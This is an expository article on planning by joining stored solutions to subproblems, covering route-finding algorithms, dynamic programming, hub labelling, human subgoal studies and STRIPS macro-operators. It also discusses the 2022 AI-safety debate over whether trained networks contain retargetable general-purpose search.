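# Planning for new goals by combining stored solutions to subproblems

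## The argument that stored solutions add up to a planner

In artificial intelligence, a planning problem consists of a start state, a goal and a set of available actions. A solution is any sequence of those actions that leads from the start state to the goal, and planning is the task of finding one. In the problem of driving from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, the states are places, the actions are drives along stretches of road, and a solution is a route.

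A program can compute a route when someone asks for one, or it can retrieve a stored one. A neural network could in principle do both. Training sets its numerical weights in advance, so whatever it has learned about roads is already in those weights at run time, when it is given a problem to solve. On the most ambitious view, a network could use this stored knowledge to plan for goals that never appeared in training, provided that it holds solutions to enough of the smaller problems that many goals have in common.

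### Search, heuristics and memoisation

Search means considering alternatives at run time and choosing among them. The crudest search for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle would list every possible route, measure them all and keep the shortest. The number of routes grows too fast with the number of junctions for any practical route-finder to work this way. A* (pronounced "A star"), the classic path-finding algorithm, builds routes outward from Los Angeles to places along the way, such as San Francisco, Sacramento and Portland. It keeps extending the most promising route, which is the one with the lowest sum of the miles covered so far and the estimated miles still to go.

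The estimate is a heuristic, a rule or estimate used to decide where a search looks first. Road-trip planners usually use the straight-line distance to the destination, which keeps the program from wasting much effort on Phoenix. One general way to find a heuristic is to drop some of the problem's constraints and solve what remains. For example, if cars didn't have to stay on roads, the best route would be a straight line, and the length of that line is a useful guide when planning the actual drive.

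A route from Los Angeles to Portland solves a subproblem, a smaller planning problem whose solution can form part of a larger plan. Portland is then an intermediate state of the trip to Seattle, or a subgoal if the planner deliberately aims for it. A* solves many such subproblems while searching and ordinarily discards the results at the end. With memoisation, a program stores the results of its computations instead of discarding them, so that it can look them up next time. This uses more memory but saves time. If the next request is for Vancouver, a program that kept the route from Los Angeles to Portland only has to find the way north from Portland and join the two legs. Dynamic programming provides the mathematics for determining when such a joined route is the best one.

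### From stored legs to new goals

Now let a trained network take the place of the program's table of routes. The argument runs as follows.

1. Different goals in the same environment share subproblems. Trips from Los Angeles to Seattle, Vancouver and Spokane can all begin with the same drive north.
2. Training on many goals leaves solutions to the shared subproblems in the network's weights.
3. When a new goal arrives, the network can look up the stored solutions that bear on it.
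4. Joining stored solutions costs far less than finding a whole plan from scratch.
5. So the network can plan for goals it never met in training.

The first step is hard to doubt for a fixed map. Most of the problems are in the third and fourth steps. A request for a route to Vancouver does not specify Portland as the intermediate state, so something has to pick it. If the network picks it by comparing many candidates, it is searching again, though over a much shorter list. The conclusion also holds only when the needed solutions are stored. If the leg from Portland to Vancouver is missing, the network has to work it out on the spot.

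### Wentworth's narrower claim

John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 15 August 2022, did much to spread the idea in AI safety. Its argument went beyond caching. Wentworth held that search doesn't have to mean generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones, a method the forum calls "babble and prune". Many of his readers had pictured search that way and concluded that no trained network would use such a wasteful method. His counterexample was someone who plans a trip to the grocery store without ever comparing whole plans. They have a full calendar and a dozen stores to choose from, so they settle the time first, because time is scarce, and then take whichever store is near. When they remember the frozen food, they move the trip to the end of the day, when they will be going straight home.

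Wentworth defined general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. This definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of "search" because it does not require the process to consider alternatives. One commenter, TurnTrout, suggested calling it "general-purpose planning" instead. Wentworth kept "search" because he wanted readers to think of algorithms like A*, which on his account also work by solving subproblems.

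In a one-paragraph side note, Wentworth describes caching solutions to common subproblems as a useful trick that mostly speeds up a search rather than steering it. He expects the trick to work for a wide variety of goals within one environment, insofar as instrumental convergence applies there. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different final goals to share intermediate goals, such as getting money and free time, which help with almost anything. The same few subproblems therefore recur, and their stored solutions remain useful.

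So Wentworth claimed only that a cache speeds up a general search, not that it can replace one. The five-step argument goes further by claiming that looking up stored solutions and joining them is enough for planning, and this needs support that his side note does not provide.

In a comment on the post, Leon Lang objected that even a constraint-driven planner must at some point generate candidates and test them, unless it can retrieve the solution in some cached form. Wentworth replied that generating and testing is fine for small subproblems but scales terribly with the number of dimensions, and that most of the algorithmic work lies in reducing a big problem to a set of small ones. If he is right, stored solutions save only the smaller part of the work, and the planner must still decide which small problems to solve.

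### Is a stored solution a heuristic?

Wentworth distinguished heuristics, which guide the search, from cached solutions, which only save time. Lucius Bushnaq disagreed in the comments, calling it a quibble over terminology. Bushnaq wrote that when a problem looks hard, the overriding general method is to find the most closely related problem that looks easy. On this view, dropping constraints and memoisation both apply this method, since a related problem can be easier because it has fewer constraints or because its answer is already known.

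Antoine de Scorraille agreed with the distinction and offered an analogy from programming. Lazy evaluation computes an expression only when another part of the program needs its value, which avoids unnecessary work. De Scorraille compared heuristics to lazy evaluation because they shrink the space a search has to cover, and cached solutions to memoisation, which covers the same space faster.

The disagreement matters more than Bushnaq's modest label suggests, because the answer depends on how closely the new problem matches the stored one. If the request is for a route from Los Angeles to Portland and that exact route is stored, the lookup just returns the answer and doesn't guide a search. But if the request is for Vancouver, the program tries going through Portland first because it has a stored route there, so the stored route guides the search. Planning for new goals is always like the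 second case, so Bushnaq's description fits it better, even though Wentworth's distinction is cleaner for exact matches.

Oliver Sourbut added a description of what retrieval involves, using the example of fitting a line to data by inverting a matrix. A practised problem-solver notices the relevant features of the problem, retrieves the standard method, judges that it will work and applies it. Someone good enough at this needs only one proposal, but even they may need to check it, because the standard method doesn't always suit the problem. If the data had too many dimensions for inversion to be practical, for example, they would need a second proposal.

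### Why a network might learn general methods

Wentworth gave two reasons to expect a trained network to contain reusable planning machinery. The first is that training favours compact methods. If a method needs only some of a network's parameters, the rest can take almost any value, so a compact method occupies a larger volume of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find it. The second is that a network trained on varied problems must be general to do well. Together, these pressures favour a few general pieces over many specialised ones.

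The other reason is recursion. Finding a way from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding a way from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A path-finder that accepts any start and goal can call itself to solve this smaller problem. Such a procedure is retargetable, meaning it takes a new goal as an input and needs no retraining. Wentworth argued that a retargetable procedure is therefore useful even in a system with only one final goal, since that goal breaks up into many others.

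Compactness is awkward support for the claim that the network stores a great deal. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) calculates how large a pure table has to be. A program that computes a function has a fixed length however many inputs it handles, while a table needs a row for each input. With *n* different questions and *n* different answers, even the most efficiently compressed table takes at least 2*n* log₂(2*n*) bits, not counting the program that reads it. A map with 1,000 places has 999,000 ordered pairs of start and goal, so by this bound a table of complete routes needs about 42 million bits. With 10,000 places, it needs about 5.5 billion bits, roughly 130 times as many.

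Joining is attractive because it avoids this growth. A store of legs to and from a few well-placed cities is far smaller than a store of whole routes. A network that joined stored legs would be a hybrid of lookup and calculation. In the comments on Harwood's post, one reader asked about another such hybrid, a program that simplifies its input by a calculation and then consults a small table. Harwood replied that the program as a whole is not a lookup table, because the calculation captures something real about the function. By the same standard, a network that selects and joins stored legs would be computing part of its plan, and the interesting question is how much of the plan it computes.

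### The case from a fixed compute budget

The best-known objection to the compactness argument, Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), appeared slightly before Wentworth's post. Vendrov argued that people who expect search inside networks are thinking like human programmers. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Vendrov used "search" more narrowly than Wentworth, to mean a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best.

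Vendrov argues that a programmer looks for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, which is usually an explicit search because program length doesn't take running time into account. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, so it is very short but extremely slow. Gradient descent instead looks for the settings that give the best approximate answer with a fixed amount of computation and memory. Vendrov's illustrative limits were 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Every operation the network uses to compare candidates is one it cannot use to run a better policy, so Vendrov expected something closer to "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" than to a search.

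The post allows several exceptions. The argument does not apply to control, the kind of goal-directed behaviour a thermostat shows when it compares the actual temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference. Search may still work better where the environment has few regularities to exploit, as when an agent faces a freshly randomised maze every time. Future training methods might also create real pressure towards brevity in what a network learns, as the small size of the genome does in evolution.

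A maze that changes every time is an exception because no route recurs, so little is worth storing beyond general know-how. Vendrov's argument and the five-step argument both depend on repetition, and both weaken without it. They differ on what the network stores. A bundle of heuristics might consist of parts of routes that can be combined to reach any destination, or of complete responses to familiar situations that can't be combined. A fixed budget favours storage over search in either case, so it supports step 2 but is little evidence for or against steps 3 to 5.

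After reading Wentworth's post, Vendrov conceded that general methods for producing heuristics, such as dropping constraints, were a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, and said the post had moved Vendrov "substantially" in that direction. Vendrov accepted the recursion argument only for recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly, and not for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

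*Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, explains that information in a transformer passes once through a fixed stack of layers, which do not share weights. If a planning method needs the same subroutine five times, the network must learn it five times in different places, and most of the saving in compactness disappears. This limit applies only within a single pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning can loop, because it takes its own earlier words as new input. The posts of 2022 hardly considered this possibility.

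Vendrov still doubted that large models are compact inside, because gradient descent favours networks with small weights, which is different from favouring short descriptions. Vendrov argued that if large models were compact, it should be possible to train copies of GPT-3 that are 10 to 100 times smaller, but in practice the limit seemed to be about a factor of two. Bushnaq answered that freeing half of a network's parameters would already be a very large effect, and that favouring small weights may be nearly the same as favouring simplicity. The factor of two now looks too low, since models with a few billion parameters outperform the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, although better data and longer training account for much of that improvement.

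Vendrov's concession has held up, at least for recurrent networks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a recurrent network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, with no planning algorithm built in. The network stores its intended future moves in particular channels of its internal state. It extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, using small learned rules for what the next step of a path looks like. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can form. The network thus assembles each path at run time, using the extension rules stored in its weights.

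### Redirecting a planner

The dispute matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because of a proposal Wentworth had made shortly before. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) imagines researchers with very good tools for reading a network's internals. If the network contains a planner that accepts any goal and a recognisable concept of, say, what the user wants, the researchers could find both and make that concept the planner's goal. Wentworth called this "Just Retarget the Search". The method would not work on a bundle of goal-specific habits, because the goal is not explicitly represented anywhere in it.

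Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that the systems people worry about would contain such a planner. He pointed out that a model limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work of finding a good plan happens in whatever produced those candidates, and changing the goal used to compare them need not change how they are produced. Wentworth answered that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal, as with straight-line distance, which helps in finding a route between any pair of cities.

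Shah and Wentworth turned out to be picturing different systems. Shah was picturing one large search for a single fixed goal, which training could fill with shortcuts specific to that goal. Wentworth meant a system that repeatedly calls a planning subroutine on new subproblems, and he proposed to redirect only the outermost call. Shah agreed that this design was plausible and saw no strong reason why redirecting it should fail, but he still expected real systems to be tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

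Shah also asked whether someone with full access to an adult human's brain could redirect that person in this way, and expected the answer to be no. Wentworth said basically yes, since people take on quite arbitrary jobs and work out how to do them, but added that in practice "most people mostly just operate out of cache" and rarely use their general planning ability. This partly supports both sides, since stored solutions could produce most everyday behaviour while a general planner handles the rest. Wentworth acknowledged that, as a result, a redirected human would behave very differently from an ordinary one.

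Another commenter on the same post brought up the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with heuristics tuned to winning. If someone wanted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever holds, the search would still work, but the heuristics would be useless. So would the endgame table, which stores exact results for positions with few pieces left. This is the exchange's strongest example against the five-step argument, because an endgame table is among the best stores of solved subproblems anyone has built. Unlike a route from Los Angeles to Portland, which stays useful whatever the driver wants in Seattle, the table's entries record who wins, and that doesn't help a player with a different aim.

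In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini and colleagues (2023) found representations of the goal inside a small maze-solving network. By altering these, they could partly control which square the simulated mouse went to. The mouse always started at the bottom left, and it was harder to steer to squares farther from the path between there and the top-right corner. So the network had something like a goal input, but also a strong habit of following that path.

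Whether stored solutions add up to a planner depends on four things. The first is what to store, since a leg of a route is still useful when the goal changes but a verdict on a chess position is not. The second is how to find useful entries when none matches the new goal. Third, the pieces must join into a plan that works, with much less computation than searching from scratch. Fourth, the method fails at some point, because a needed piece is missing or the situation is unfamiliar, and the planner then has to go back to searching.

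## Dynamic programming and common intermediate states

Dynamic programming solves a problem by solving each of its overlapping subproblems once and combining the results. For example, the best route from Los Angeles to Seattle combines the best route from Los Angeles to Portland with the best route from Portland to Seattle, but only if it goes through Portland.

Richard Bellman developed the theory of dynamic programming in the early 1950s for problems that involve a series of decisions. Listing every possible series soon becomes impractical, as it does with routes, and Bellman argued in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) that it also requires more information than necessary. Someone with a rule for what to do in the current state doesn't need to know the later decisions yet, because they can apply the same rule when they reach the later states.

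### When stored answers combine

A problem has optimal substructure if every part of a best solution is itself a best solution to its subproblem. Shortest routes have this property. If the shortest route from Los Angeles to Seattle passes through Portland, its first part must be the shortest route from Los Angeles to Portland, because otherwise replacing that part with a shorter route would shorten the whole trip. Bellman's principle of optimality generalizes this argument to any best sequence of decisions. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to.

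The property fails when the time a leg takes depends on how the traveller got to its start. A driver who takes the fastest road to Portland might arrive with an empty tank, while a slower road passes a filling station. The best trip to Seattle could then begin with the slower road. The usual fix is to include the missing fact in the state, so that "Portland with a full tank" and "Portland with an empty tank" become different states. This restores optimal substructure but increases the number of states and so the size of the store.

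The other requirement is that subproblems overlap, meaning that the same ones come up repeatedly. In a city grid of ten blocks by ten, there are 184,756 equally short routes between opposite corners, but only 121 junctions. A program that examined each route separately would work out the way from the central junction to the far corner thousands of times, while a program that stored an answer for each junction would work it out once. If the routes had no junctions in common, storing answers would save no work.

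### The Bellman equation for one goal

Fix a goal *g* and write *d*(*s*) for the length of the shortest route from a state *s* to that goal. The distance from the goal to itself is zero. For every other state, the Bellman equation is

*d*(*s*) = min over neighbours *s′* of [ *c*(*s*, *s′*) + *d*(*s′*) ]

where *c*(*s*, *s′*) is the cost of the single step from *s* to *s′*. In words, the distance from a junction is the length of the best next road plus the distance that remains at the end of it. RAND's *On a routing problem* (1956) records Bellman's application of the method to a set of cities joined by roads of varying quality. His algorithm starts from a guess and improves it in rounds, and it reaches the exact answer after a limited number of them.

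Once the table of distances is complete, a driver needs almost no planning and never has to look further than the next junction. At each junction, they add the length of each road out to the distance stored for its far end, and take the road with the smallest sum.

This holds only for the goal the table was built for. Suppose a table of distances to Seattle lists two towns, each 100 miles away. The towns could be next door or 200 miles apart on opposite sides of the city, and the table would be the same. A driver who wants to get from one town to the other needs a new table of distances to the second town.

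The old table still provides limits. If roads are equally long in both directions, the distance between two towns is at least the difference between their distances to Seattle and at most the sum. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) describes a method called ALT that uses the lower limit to guide A*. ALT stores every junction's distance to a few landmarks. To estimate the remaining distance from a junction, it compares the junction's and the goal's distances to each landmark and takes the largest difference. This works much better than straight-line distance, which speeds up a search for the quickest route only slightly or not at all. A table made for one goal can thus serve as a heuristic for another, much as Bushnaq held in the exchange with Wentworth, but it isn't a solution.

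### The joining rule

To answer questions about any goal, the table needs a second index, so that *d*(*s*, *g*) is the distance from any state *s* to any goal *g*. One way to fill it is to solve the Bellman equation again for each goal. Jurgenson, Avner and colleagues (2020), in *Sub-Goal Trees*, observe that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, usually handles many goals in this way, by treating the goal as part of the state. Algorithms designed for all pairs use a different equation, the joining rule:

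*d*(*s*, *g*) = min over *w* of [ *d*(*s*, *w*) + *d*(*w*, *g*) ]

Here *w* can be any state. The rule holds because one way to get from *s* to *g* is to travel through *w*, so the true distance can't be greater than the sum. If *w* lies on a shortest route, the distance equals the sum. The Bellman equation is the special case in which *w* must be one step from *s*.

This is why a table for all pairs isn't tied to one goal the way a table for Seattle is. Each entry is the solution for one pair and also forms part of the solutions for other pairs.

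The rule is circular as a method for filling the table, because *d*(*s*, *w*) might itself depend on *d*(*s*, *g*). *All-Pairs Shortest Paths*, a textbook chapter (Erickson, 2017), removes the circularity by limiting the number of steps in a route. The program starts with the known single steps. It joins pairs of these to get the best routes of up to two steps, then joins pairs of those to get the best routes of up to four, and so on. The alternative is to lengthen every route one step at a time. For a path of eight steps, the two methods progress as follows.

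| Round | Longest stretch covered by joining | Longest stretch covered by adding one step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | finished | 5 |
| 5 | finished | 6 |
| 6 | finished | 7 |
| 7 | finished | 8 |

Joining covers the path in three rounds and one-step extension in seven. For a path of 1,000 steps, the figures are 10 and 999.

Joining takes fewer rounds than one-step extension, but it doesn't always take less work. In each round, joining tries every possible *w* for every pair of states, which takes *n*³ sums for *n* states. One-step extension tries only the roads that lead directly into each goal. If every place has a direct road to every other, joining needs far fewer sums overall. On real maps, where each junction has only a few roads, joining can need more sums in total, although having fewer rounds still helps a computer that handles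 many sums at once.

The Floyd–Warshall algorithm applies the joining rule in a single pass. It takes each state in turn as *w* and, for every pair of states, replaces the table entry if going through *w* is shorter than the best route found so far. After each turn, the table holds the shortest routes that pass only through states already used as *w*, so at the end it holds the shortest routes overall. This takes about *n*³ additions. Robert Floyd published the algorithm in 1962, building on work by Stephen Warshall, though Erickson traces the technique back to Stephen Kleene in 1951.

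Suppose the table starts with only three approximate distances: 385 miles from Los Angeles to Sacramento, 580 from Sacramento to Portland, and 175 from Portland to Seattle. When the program uses Sacramento as the intermediate stop, it adds the first two and enters 965 miles for Los Angeles to Portland. When it then uses Portland, it adds 175 to 965 and enters 1,140 for Los Angeles to Seattle. If it uses Portland first, it enters 755 miles for Sacramento to Seattle, then gets the same 1,140 when it uses Sacramento. The order doesn't matter because the program stores each combined distance and can use it in later sums.

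### The size of the full table

A table for all pairs has *n*² entries. The road network of Western Europe, the standard test map for route-planning software, has 18 million junctions, so its full table would have about 324 trillion entries. Bast and colleagues estimated that this table would take about six days to fill on one processor core and would take up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes). The map itself takes up less than half a gigabyte.

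The time to compute such a table has recently fallen, at least in theory. For decades, the fastest algorithms for general maps improved on *n*³ only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of *n*. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the time to the order of *n*^2.9995 for distances that are whole numbers of moderate size. The AI model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm and verified the main results with the proof checker Lean. Applying the joining rule once to a whole table takes as long as finding all the distances, up to a constant factor, so the same bound applies to it.

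The result overturned a long-standing assumption in complexity theory but makes little difference to a route planner. With 18 million junctions, the smaller exponent would cut running time by less than 1 percent, even if the new algorithm added no overhead. The table also stays the same size, because it still needs an entry for every pair of junctions.

### Routes that share a hub

A store can be much smaller when many routes pass through the same place. If there are 100 starting points on one side of a river, 100 goals on the other, and a single bridge, there are 10,000 possible trips. Since every trip crosses the bridge, it's enough to store the 100 distances to the bridge and the 100 distances from it. The length of each trip is then the sum of two of these 200 numbers. If there were a second bridge that the store left out, the sums would still describe real routes, but some of those routes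 would be longer than necessary.

Long road trips converge on the same few motorways and junctions, and transit-node routing makes use of this. The program picks a small set of important junctions, called transit nodes, and stores the distances between all pairs of them. For every other junction, it stores the distances to its access nodes, which are the transit nodes where routes out of the area first join the main network. To find the shortest distance from a start to a goal, the program adds three distances: from the start to one of its access nodes, from there to one of the goal's access nodes, and from there to the goal. It does this for every combination of access nodes and keeps the smallest total.

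Arz, Luxen and Sanders (2013), in *Transit Node Routing Reconsidered*, tested this on a map of Western Europe with 10,000 transit nodes. Each junction had about eight access nodes on average, so a typical query compared about 64 totals. The stored data took up 147 bytes per junction, and the average query took 1.38 millionths of a second.

Some trips are too short to reach a transit node. The program runs a quick check for such trips and hands them to an ordinary search algorithm, which took over 20 times as long as a lookup. The check is cautious, so it also sends some queries to search needlessly. Only 0.58 percent of the test queries went to search, but the test used pairs of junctions chosen at random across a continent, and most such pairs are far apart. Short trips, such as drives across town, went to search much more often. With 14,000 transit nodes, the program used search for 99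 percent of queries when the goal was about the 1,000th-nearest junction to the start, and for 47 percent when it was about the 33,000th-nearest.

Hub labelling stores a label for each junction instead of a separate table of transit nodes. The label lists hubs and the distance to each. The program chooses the labels so that, for any two junctions, at least one hub on a shortest route between them appears in both labels. To answer a query, it adds the two stored distances for each hub the labels share and takes the smallest sum. This is the joining rule with *w* limited to the short list of shared hubs.

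Bast and colleagues compared these methods on the same map. Their baseline was Dijkstra's algorithm, which works like A* without a heuristic and spreads out from the start in all directions. They also included contraction hierarchies, which add shortcuts to the map so that a search can skip minor junctions. The times are averages for finding the distance between two random junctions, and the full-table times are projections.

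| Method | Storage (GiB) | Preparation time | Query time (millionths of a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 0.4 | none | 2,195,080 |
| Contraction hierarchies | 0.4 | 5 minutes | 110 |
| Transit-node routing | 2.5 | 22 minutes | 2.09 |
| Hub labels | 18.8 | 37 minutes | 0.56 |
| Full table of all pairs | 1,208,359 | 145.5 hours | 0.06 |

Hub labels take up about 64,000 times less space than the full table and are only about nine times slower. Contraction hierarchies still search, but with shortcuts that add little to the size of the map, they examine 280 junctions per query instead of 9.3 million. Storing solutions therefore provides most of its benefit well before the store is large enough to replace search.

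### Why a few hubs are enough for roads

These methods are exact on any map, but they are fast and compact only on some. Researchers introduced a measure called highway dimension to explain the difference. *On the Complexity of Hub Labeling* (2015) defines it as the smallest number *h* such that, for any place and any distance *r*, some set of at most *h* places touches every shortest route that is longer than roughly *r* and passes near that place. If *h* is small, long routes through any region, whether a suburb or a whole country, pass through a few points.

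According to *Shortest path queries, graph partitioning and covering problems* (2018), a map with a small highway dimension provably has labels with few hubs, and there is evidence that most real road networks have one. The evidence is indirect because the exact value is hard to compute. *Hierarchy of Transportation Network Parameters and Hardness Results* (2019) lists several competing definitions and notes that computing the value is NP-hard for two of them, so no known method is practical for every large map. The best support for the idea is a successful prediction. Researchers devised highway dimension to explain why earlier methods worked so well, and their analysis implied that hub labels, which nobody had yet implemented for road networks, would also be fast on them. When programmers implemented hub labels, the method was the fastest available.

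Which places serve as hubs depends on whether the driver wants the quickest route or the shortest. Arz and colleagues repeated their test on the same roads, looking for the shortest route instead of the quickest. Motorways carry many long trips because they are fast, and they lose much of this advantage when only distance counts. The average number of access nodes rose from about eight to 18, and the query time rose nearly fivefold, to 6.7 millionths of a second. A store of common intermediate states therefore works for any destination, but it has to be rebuilt if the driver starts choosing routes by a different criterion.

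Bast and colleagues note that on other kinds of map, the average label can, in the worst case, need a number of hubs proportional to *n*, which makes the labels together comparable in size to the full table. Planar maps, in which roads never cross by bridge or tunnel, need fewer hubs because a fairly small set of junctions always splits them into separate parts. *Hardness of Exact Distance Queries in Sparse Graphs Through Hub Labeling* (2019) describes a scheme that applies such splits repeatedly and needs on the order of √*n* hubs per label, or about 4,200 for a planar map with 18 million junctions.

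### Bottlenecks and what people store

In planning problems other than road navigation, the counterpart of a hub is a bottleneck, a state that connects two otherwise separate regions. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) simulated an agent that learned by trial and error to find its way through four rooms connected by doorways. An agent given ready-made routines for reaching the doorways found the shortest path much sooner than an agent without any routines. But stored solutions can do harm if they lead to the wrong places. An agent given routines for reaching the corners of the rooms learned more slowly than the agent that had none.

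Solway and colleagues scored a set of routines by how likely an agent with those routines would be to behave perfectly if it made all its choices at random. Formally, the score is the probability of the best behaviour given the set of routines, averaged over all the policies (complete rules for what to do in each state) that the agent could have. When all policies are equally likely, the score is the fraction of them that solve every task in the shortest way.

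Suppose 100 tasks all involve crossing the same room in five moves, with four options for each move. An agent with no routines has to get 500 choices right, and the chance of doing so at random is 1 in 4^500. An agent that can store a routine for crossing the room has to get the five moves right only once. Each task then takes one choice among five options, the four ordinary moves and the routine, so the chance of getting everything right is 1 in (4^5 × 5^100). The information needed to specify the right behaviour falls from 1,000 bits to about 242.

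Adding a second routine that none of the tasks needs gives every task six options instead of five and raises the total to about 268 bits. Under this criterion, a routine is worth storing only if it saves more bits in the tasks that use it than it adds to all the others. Solway and colleagues proved that the set of routines with the best score also minimises the geometric mean of the number of trial-and-error attempts and gives the shortest description of the behaviour. In the four rooms, the best set consists of routines for reaching the doorways.

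They then tested whether people divide up problems in the same way. Forty volunteers learned the layout of an imaginary town with ten locations. They never saw a map, only which locations were next to each other. Every location had three neighbours, so none stood out. The volunteers then chose where to put a bus stop that would help them make deliveries between random locations. After an adjustment for chance, they picked the two locations at the town's bottleneck 4.4 times as often as the others.

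Three smaller experiments gave similar evidence. When ten volunteers were asked to name any location on the route between two others, they tended to name the bottleneck. Another 21 judged whether a given location lay on a route, and they answered faster when it was the bottleneck. In the third experiment, 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Some of the problems had two equally short solutions, one of which crossed fewer of the region boundaries predicted by the theory. Seventeen people mostly chose that solution, and seven mostly chose the other.

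The samples were small, and the researchers had designed the towns around obvious bottlenecks. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested 806 people on 30 randomly selected layouts. Their theory scores a set of subgoals by the quality of the resulting plans minus the time it takes to compute them. It fitted people's choices better than the criterion of Solway and colleagues did. A simple measure called betweenness centrality, which counts how many shortest routes pass through a state, fitted best. Programs for hub labelling can use almost the same measure to pick hubs.

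Correa and colleagues also found that the value of a subgoal depends on the search method. In a simple grid, aiming for the midpoint first reduced the work for two systematic search algorithms but increased it for a random walk, which would often have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint.

### Choosing the intermediate state is a search

The joining rule takes a minimum over *w*, which requires comparing the possible values of *w*. Jurgenson, Groshev and Tamar (2019), in an earlier paper on sub-goal trees, describe this step as "effectively a search for the next sub-goal". They use "search" broadly, to cover comparisons made either in advance or at run time. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm makes all of its comparisons in advance, so a program with the full table can look up any distance at run time without searching. A program with a smaller store has to make some of the comparisons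 when the query arrives, which is search in the ordinary sense.

The amount of search that remains depends on the number of candidate intermediate states. With a single bridge, there is only one candidate. Transit-node routing compares about 64 combinations. Without a short list, a planner on the map of Western Europe would have to consider all 18 million junctions as possible values of *w*, about twice the number that Dijkstra's algorithm examines on an average query. Using the store would then save no work over searching the map directly. A neural network that joins learned distances has the same problem unless training has also taught it which intermediate states to consider.

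The search grows when a plan needs several intermediate states in a row. With ten candidates for each of three states, there are 1,000 possible sequences. Dynamic programming reduces the work here too, to about 210 sums, because the planner finds the best way to reach each candidate for one state before moving on to the next. But it still needs a short list of candidates for each state.

More hubs also make the store larger. With three bridges between the 100 starts and the 100 goals, a planner would store 600 distances and compare three sums for each trip. With 50 bridges, it would store 10,000 distances, as many as the full table, and still compare 50 sums for each trip.

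## Stored action sequences, from macro-operators to AI agents' plan caches

A driver with a table of distances still has to work out each turn. A planner can instead store the turns themselves, as a sequence of actions to replay whenever the same leg comes up. Researchers call such a sequence a macro-operator, or macro, when the planner uses it as a single action. A macro saves more work than a stored distance but fails more easily. Every action in it has to be possible when the planner reaches it, so one closed road can make the whole sequence unusable.

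### Memo functions

Memoisation takes its name from *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, where the British AI researcher Donald Michie (1968) proposed a way for programs to get faster with experience while running. Each function would have a "rule part" that computes answers and a "rote part" that stores them. The computer would automatically choose which part to use and store every answer it computed by rule.

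Robin Popplestone wrote the routines that put this into practice. Popplestone (1998), in a summary also titled *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*, reproduces Michie's example, a factorial function with room for 100 stored answers. The function computes the factorial of *n* by multiplying *n* by the factorial of *n* − 1, so it calls itself on smaller and smaller numbers. A program that has computed the factorial of 10 has therefore also stored the factorials of all the smaller numbers, and it needs only two more multiplications to reach the factorial of 12. The stored answers help with a new number only because the rule specifies how to build a larger factorial from a smaller one.

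Michie (1982) later reported figures for the trade-off between speed and memory in a chess classification task. Looking up the answer in a table took 1.12 milliseconds and searching for it took 7.67, but the table needed about 32 times as much memory as the search program. A decision tree that another program had learned from the table was slightly faster than the table and almost as small as the search program.

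### Generalised robot plans

In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) applied the idea to planning. Their planner, STRIPS, controlled a mobile robot that drove between rooms and pushed boxes. For each action, STRIPS stores the preconditions, the facts the action makes true and the facts it makes false. To make a plan, STRIPS takes a goal that isn't true yet, finds an action that makes the goal true, and treats that action's preconditions as the next subgoal. When several actions could help, it searches through the alternatives.

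After solving a problem, STRIPS generalised the plan by replacing particular objects with variables. A plan to push box 2 next to box 1 and leave by a certain door became a plan to push any box next to any other and leave by any door, provided the robot and both boxes start in the same room.

STRIPS stored each generalised plan in a triangle table, which records what every action needs and which earlier action provides it. Anything that no earlier action provides must be true at the start. From this table, STRIPS could extract a section of an old plan and immediately determine when it would work and what it would achieve. In one test, it reused a plan with the box-pushing steps removed from the middle.

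Fikes and colleagues gave STRIPS five problems in a row, with and without stored plans. STRIPS had no stored plans for the first problem. The results for the other four follow, with times in minutes and seconds.

| Problem | Time without stored plans | Time with stored plans | Search tree without | Search tree with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9:42 | 3:54 | 33 nodes | 9 nodes |
| 3 | 7:03 | 6:34 | 22 nodes | 14 nodes |
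| 4 | 14:09 | 4:37 | 51 nodes | 9 nodes |
| 5 | not solved | 9:13 | not solved | 14 nodes |

The fifth problem is the best early evidence that stored plans can be combined to reach a new goal. The robot had to open a door, get to a fourth room and push together two pairs of boxes. STRIPS solved it by joining two complete stored plans, one for getting through a closed door and one for entering a room and pushing boxes. The box-pushing plan came from a problem with only three boxes, but its generalised form was "push one box to a second, then a third to a fourth". This fitted the new problem, although nobody had designed it to.

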